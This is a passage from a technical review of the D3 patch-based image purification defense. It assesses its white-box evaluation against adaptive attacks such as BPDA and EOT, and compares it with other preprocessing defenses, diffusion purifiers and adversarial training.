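Without randomization, D3 lost most of its protection against an attacker who knew of it. Accuracy fell to 13.0% under DeepFool and 34.4% under FGSM. (The 2018 version doesn't give the setting for these two figures.) An undefended network kept 9.2% accuracy under grey-box DeepFool, so the deterministic version of D3 raised accuracy by about four points. With randomization, accuracy under DeepFool was 28.7%, 31.0% and 34.3% for the three settings.

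The 2018 version of the preprint presents this attack as novel. In the same month, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) published a more general form of the idea, called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The 2019 version of the preprint equates the two. BPDA runs the defense unchanged on the forward pass. On the backward pass, which computes gradients, it substitutes a smooth function that behaves similarly. If a defense returns roughly the image it receives, the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose derivative is 1, and this gives the formula above.

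The paper deserves credit for including this test and its 13.0% result, which makes the defense look weak but is the most useful number in the paper for judging the other results. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that an attack works with a defense's randomness switched off, then switching it on again. This test does that for D3. The result confirms that gradients at T(x) are good enough to defeat the patch matching, and it suggests that about 20 of the final 34 points depend on the random choices of atoms.

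### What the white-box test leaves open

The preprint leaves out details that determine whether those points are real. It says that the attack computes gradients at T(x) and adds the resulting noise to x, which could mean two things. In one reading, the attack runs D3 once, finds noise v that makes the network misclassify T(x) + v, and adds v to the original image. The classifier then receives T(x + v), which the attack never computes. In the other reading, the attack runs D3 again after every step and adjusts the noise accordingly. The two readings are equivalent for FGSM, which takes only one step. For DeepFool, the second could be much stronger, and it is what BPDA normally involves.

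The number of steps is also missing. Athalye and colleagues explain that each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong but the errors average out over many steps. They used between 100 and 10,000 steps. DeepFool usually stops after a few, as soon as the label changes, and Guo and colleagues fixed it at five. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how much this can matter. It re-examined a CIFAR-10 defense with a reported accuracy of 48%. With the same type of attack, tripling the step size reduced the accuracy to 26%, and raising the number of steps to 250 reduced it further to 10%.

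Partly for this reason, many researchers now use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings and automatic checks that each attack has run long enough, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains. Using it on D3 would remove the doubt about step counts, but its gradient-based attacks would still need a substitute for T to work properly.

The preprint also doesn't report whether the attack averaged its gradients over many random draws. With a single draw, the attacker designs noise for one selection of atoms, but the classifier then uses another. Part of the rise from 13.0% to 34.3% could come from this mismatch. If so, a better attack would remove that part of the gain.

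The identity function is also a rather crude substitute for D3. Choosing an atom gives the attacker no gradient, but D3 multiplies each chosen atom by a weight that depends smoothly on the image. While the choices stay the same, T is a linear function of the patch, so an attacker could hold the chosen atoms fixed and backpropagate through the weights.

The four-pixel patch from the previous section shows the difference. D3 rebuilt it from (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2. Suppose the network's gradient at the cleaned patch is (3, −1, 0, 0). An attacker who uses the identity as a substitute adds noise along (3, −1, 0, 0), and D3 keeps only the part along (1, 1, 0, 0), so noise of length 1 raises the loss by 0.63. An attacker who uses the derivative of T with the atoms held fixed adds noise along (1, 1, 0, 0) from the start. D3 keeps all of that noise, and the loss rises by 1.41. Real patches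 have 256 pixels and are rebuilt from four atoms, so D3 could remove much of the noise from an attack based on the identity, although some of the removed part may still help the attack by changing which atoms D3 selects. The preprint does not report an attack of this kind.

The tables report accuracy for each attack separately and at only one noise level. An attacker can try several attacks on each image and keep whichever works, so accuracy against someone who uses both DeepFool and FGSM would be at most 34.3%. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as safe only if it is classified correctly under every attack. They also recommend increasing the noise until accuracy reaches zero, because accuracy above zero under unlimited noise is a sign that the attack is faulty.

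### "34.4% against 0%"

The 2019 version compares D3's white-box accuracy of 34.4% (34.3% in the 2018 table) with 0% for earlier defenses, including image quilting and a method by Xie and colleagues that randomly resizes and pads the image. The 0% figures come from Athalye and colleagues, who tested those defenses under quite different conditions.

| | D3 | Image quilting | Random resizing and padding |
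|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | Inception v3 |
| Attacker's goal | Any wrong label | One chosen wrong label | One chosen wrong label |
| Steps | Not stated | 100 to 10,000 | 100 to 10,000 |
| Averages over random draws | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Noise limit | 0.06 of image length | 0.01 of image length | 8 grey levels per pixel |
| Accuracy | 34.4% | 0% | 0% |

For a typical photograph, eight grey levels per pixel is about 0.06 of the image's length, so the last column allows roughly as much noise as D3's test. Quilting's accuracy fell to 0% with a sixth of that noise. In both cases the attacker also had to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. The attacks on the older defenses still succeeded completely, most likely because they were much better attacks, with many steps and averaged gradients. The 2019 paper rightly quotes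 the older defenses' accuracy under the strongest known attack, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, but D3's figure comes from an attack that may have been far weaker. The 34-point gap therefore doesn't show that D3 is more robust than quilting, which would require running the same attack on both.

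## How similar defenses fared against attacks designed for them

Apart from the white-box test in the preprint, nobody seems to have published an adaptive attack on D3, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defense. *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (Niu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes D3's patch scheme but does not attack it. The best evidence on how well D3 would resist an adaptive attack therefore comes from its mathematics and from attacks on similar defenses.

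### Obfuscated gradients and averaging over randomness

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses that look robust because they leave the attack without usable gradients. The adversarial examples still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient can't find them. D3 combines two common causes of obfuscated gradients, a non-differentiable step and random choices that change the gradient on every run.

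BPDA deals with non-differentiable steps by using a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. For random choices, attackers use Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Let t be one random draw of the defense and f the attacker's objective. The attacker wants noise that works on average over the draws, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x)).

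At each step, the attacker runs the defense n times on the current image, each time with a new random draw, then averages the n gradients and moves the image in that direction. Averaging tends to cancel out the effects of any single draw, so the attacker doesn't need to know which draw the defender will use. Athalye and colleagues used only ten draws per step against a defense that randomly switches off neurons, and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

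D3 does some of this averaging itself when it combines the 16 overlapping patches that cover each pixel. If the random errors in those patches are independent, the standard deviation of their average is a quarter of that of a single patch.

### Why D3's choice of atoms hides little

D3 is linear in the patch as long as its choice of atoms stays the same, so an attacker can write down its exact derivative. Suppose D3 has chosen the atoms s₁, …, s_κ for a patch p. In round i it subtracts from the current remainder r the part that lies along sᵢ, which leaves (I − sᵢsᵢᵀ)r, where I is the identity matrix. The output q is the original patch minus whatever remains after κ rounds:

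q = Mp, where M = I − (I − s_κs_κᵀ)···(I − s₁s₁ᵀ).

The matrix M is the derivative, and it depends only on which atoms D3 chose. An attacker can multiply the network's gradient g at D3's output by Mᵀ to get the gradient at D3's input. In the earlier four-pixel example, M replaces the first two pixels with their average and the last two with theirs. Averaging the overlapping patches is also linear, so the same holds for the whole image.

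Ordinary deep-learning software would compute this derivative automatically, treating the index of each chosen atom as a constant, as it does for max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values. ResNet-50 has a max-pooling layer, and attackers backpropagate through it without difficulty.

The preprint relies on the same property. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe T as a linear projection near an image. Their theoretical argument for robustness depends on the Jacobian of T (the matrix of its derivatives) having a low rank, and an attacker needs that same Jacobian.

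Image quilting gives an attacker less gradient information than D3 does. It pastes in stored patches without adjusting their weights, so its output doesn't change until a different patch becomes the best match, and its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues still reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%.

The calculation becomes harder once the noise is large enough to change D3's choices, because M then changes too. An extreme case is k-winners-take-all, a defense that keeps only the k largest outputs of a network layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers wanted tiny changes to the input to change which outputs are kept, making the gradient useless. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* includes a successful attack on it. D3's designers instead wanted a high matching rate, and the higher that rate is, the larger the input changes over which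 an attacker can rely on the gradient.

The identity function, which the preprint used to stand in for D3, is probably a worse substitute than M. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that the identity works fairly well for blurring filters and JPEG compression, which barely change a clean image, but much less well for methods that change it more. D3 changes a clean image by about 17% of its length.

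### The record since 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. The table gives some of the results.

| Defense | Images | Noise limit | Defenders' figure | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest transformation from Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.01 of image length | Over 60% | 0% |
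| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 8 grey levels per pixel | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 8 grey levels per pixel | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 8 grey levels per pixel | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 8 grey levels per pixel | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10 | 8 grey levels per pixel | Not reduced | 47% |

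For the first row, Athalye and colleagues give the root-mean-square noise as 0.005 in a table and 0.05 in the text. Only 0.005 fits the relative size of 0.01 they also state, since the pixels of a typical photograph have a root mean square of about 0.5. Noise of 0.005 is little more than one grey level.

The designers of two of these defenses had considered stronger attacks and dismissed them. Xie and colleagues wrote that attacking a larger set of random resizings would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues did it using EOT, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten runs. The PixelDefend team thought backpropagating through their long image-cleaning procedure would take too much computation and that the gradients would vanish. BPDA avoided both problems by not backpropagating through the procedure.

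Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of bits showing which thresholds it exceeds. In its designers' own tests, noise made for a different network reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. A white-box attacker knows more about the network and should do at least as well, so their white-box attack was evidently failing.

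Later in 2018, Athalye and Carlini reduced the accuracy of two more ImageNet defenses to 0% while changing each pixel by at most four grey levels. Pixel Deflection randomly replaces some pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. They defeated it with BPDA alone. The other defense was the denoiser of Liao and colleagues, which the preprint compares with D3. The denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network, so Athalye and Carlini used standard projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and trims the noise to the permitted size after each.

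By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive evaluation, but the results still weren't reliable. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports successful attacks on all thirteen defenses it covers, which came from leading conferences. One was ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and fills in the gaps by assuming that the image has a simple overall structure. Another used a sparse Fourier transform. For both, the paper stresses attacking the whole pipeline, including any pre-processing. It also warns that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had worked on an earlier defense without adjusting it to the new one. The preprint's use of the identity function for D3 may be an example of this.

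Like Liao and colleagues, Niu and colleagues found that removing most of the noise can help very little. They took the FGSM noise for 10,000 ImageNet images, erased a random share of it, and added the rest to the clean images. With noise of eight grey levels, erasing 80% raised a ResNet-152's accuracy only from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on clean images. Erasing the noise in random patches didn't help either. D3 did much better in its grey-box FGSM test, at 67%, perhaps because its network had been fine-tuned on D3's output. Still, the experiment by Niu and colleagues gives little reason to assume that the patches D3 fails to match are harmless.

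### How much protection randomness gives

Some defenders responded to these attacks by adding more randomness. BaRT, from 2019, picks from 25 image transformations with random settings, and nobody broke it for about three years. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) examines why such defenses fail in general, and two of its findings matter for D3.

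Gao and colleagues argue that most random defenses aren't random enough to require expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over several random draws. Athalye and colleagues had attacked Guo and colleagues' transformations with 1,000 steps and 30 draws per step. Gao and colleagues kept the 1,000 steps but used one draw per step and made each step a hundred times smaller. Their attack still succeeded in 99.0% of cases, with a thirtieth of the gradient computations. An attack with 200 steps and one draw per step succeeded every time against random resizing.

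Small steps work because each one uses a new random draw, so the attack averages over the randomness as it proceeds. Averaging over several draws at each step (EOT) helped when the randomness was much stronger. Against heavy random noise on ImageNet, 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded in 40.3% of cases, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each.

A test of D3 with one random draw per step could therefore be adequate if it took many small steps and reran D3 at each one. The preprint's DeepFool test probably took too few steps for the randomness to average out.

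The other finding is that training a network to tolerate a defense's randomness removes much of the protection. Gao and colleagues prove this for a simple case with two classes, whose values follow bell curves centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier uses only the sign of a value. The defense adds a random amount with a mean of 1, which pushes many values from the negative class over the boundary. The defender can move the boundary to compensate, then take a majority vote over many random draws.

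The following figures come from a separate calculation using their formulas, for an attacker who can shift each value by 0.5 and a defense whose random amount has a standard deviation of 1.

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| Random shift, old boundary | 71% | 86% | 61% |
| Random shift, new boundary | 76% | 84% | 64% |
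| New boundary and majority vote | 84% | 82% | 69% |

The defense lowers total accuracy under attack. It seems to help if one counts only the answers that were correct before the attack, but this apparent gain comes from making mistakes on clean inputs, and it disappears as the defender repairs the clean accuracy.

Gao and colleagues found the same pattern on ten ImageNet classes with up to six of BaRT's transformations. Fine-tuning the network on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

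D3's network was fine-tuned in the same way, and randomization reduces its clean accuracy very little, so it has evidently learned to cope with whichever atoms D3 picks. If Gao and colleagues' finding carries over, a thorough attack should bring accuracy down towards the 13.0% of the version without randomness, or lower. Nobody has tested this prediction. The preprint also reports plain accuracy under attack, so its figures don't have the counting problem in the example above.

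### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification is today's main successor to defenses like D3. It adds random noise to the incoming image to drown out the attacker's noise, then uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise step by step, to produce a clean image. The method is far more sophisticated than D3's patch matching, but its evaluations have had similar problems.

Early tests overestimated these purifiers' robustness, partly because backpropagating through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. *ADBM* (2024) reduced the memory needed by recomputing intermediate results, and its attack combined exact gradients with many steps and random draws. Under this attack, the accuracy of DiffPure, a well-known purifier, fell from 90.49% on clean images to 45.83%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites the 45.83% figure as evidence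 that earlier estimates were too high.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests diffusion-based purifiers against an attacker who also knows the random draws. It concludes that they mostly rely on randomness to evade the attack and are poor at removing the attacker's noise. D3's drop to 13.0% without randomization looks very similar.

More recent results vary with the attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) estimates worst-case accuracy at 14.1% for a purifier limited to nine diffusion steps, using 64 images that were classified correctly before the attack. In *TARO* (2026), the DiffBreak attack reduced two standard purifiers to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while newer purifiers held up better. DiffBreak makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits how different the image looks rather than the size of the noise, so this 0.0% isn't comparable with the figures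 above. The result is still relevant to D3 because its atoms probably also contain mostly low frequencies.

Even careful attacks may miss adversarial examples. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) attacked two diffusion purifiers using exact gradients and averaging over noise draws. On 20 web pages, running the attack for longer lowered accuracy by another 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 for the other. When the attack could change pixels by up to 128 grey levels, half the full range, the purifiers still scored 30% and 35% on ten pages. Accuracy that high under such large changes suggests the attack was still missing adversarial examples. Audigier, Bas and colleagues (2026), in *Research activities in Integrity*, likewise warn that standard attacks on randomized networks lead to overly optimistic conclusions.

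### The defenders' replies

Some defenders argue that the attacks assume the attacker knows too much. Guo and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that their own defense may be stronger when the attacker doesn't know the exact quilting process. *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) relies entirely on secrecy. The attacker may have the network but can neither inspect nor query the pre-processing step, which a key protects.

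This can work if the secret is hard to guess and the attacker can't learn it from the system's outputs. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that attackers can often work out the pre-processing because there are few common choices, and proposes encrypting the input with a secret key instead. D3's dictionaries are harder to guess than a JPEG setting, but an attacker doesn't necessarily need the exact atoms. In Athalye and Carlini's experience, defenses that fail against white-box attacks also tend to fail against black-box ones.

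Randomness has some value against attackers who can send only a few queries, because it makes the answers noisy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a blog post about their paper, but they found no evidence that random pre-processing works in the white-box setting. An attacker with more queries may be able to infer the transformation and average over it on a local copy.

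Another reply is that pre-processing was never meant to work alone. *Shield* (2018), which defends images with JPEG compression, recommends combining its method with other defenses. But combined defenses have a poor record. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network didn't make it more robust, and adding thermometer encoding made such a network less robust. This usually happens because the defender trains the combined system against an attack that doesn't work properly on it.

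*Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes training the pre-processing model on attacks against the full system. It finds that an attacker can make a model trained without such attacks add more noise than it removes. D3 can also add more noise than it removes when noise changes its choice of atoms, but adopting this training would mean giving up one of its main aims, avoiding training on adversarial examples.

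### Adversarial training today

Adversarial training has held up better than any of the pre-processing defenses above. The version that kept 47% accuracy in 2018 trains on noise from PGD, a much stronger attack than the FGSM used in earlier attempts. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) reports 67% and 71% accuracy under attack for two newer CIFAR-10 networks at the same noise limit, with clean accuracy of 92% and 93%.

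Adversarial training now works on ImageNet too, although the D3 preprint described ImageNet as a limitation of the method. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public ranking of models tested with AutoAttack. Their accuracy averages 46.69% under adversarial noise of up to four grey levels per pixel. The best model reaches 62.12% under the same noise limit and 78.80% on clean images. The newest models in the ranking date from 2024.

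These figures cover only small pixel changes. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images on which pairs of robust models disagreed and asked people to choose between the two models' labels. Each of the four models matched people's choices about half the time, no better than chance, although people largely agreed with each other.

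Of those four, a ResNet-101 is the closest to D3's ResNet-50, with 71.0% accuracy on clean images and 42.2% under AutoAttack at four grey levels. D3 with randomization had 68.2% on clean images and 34.3% under a weaker attack with roughly twice as much noise, so the robustness figures aren't directly comparable. The loss in clean accuracy is easier to compare. According to Bunzel, adversarially trained ImageNet models lose 8.5 points on average relative to ordinary models with the same architecture, while D3 with randomization loses about eight.
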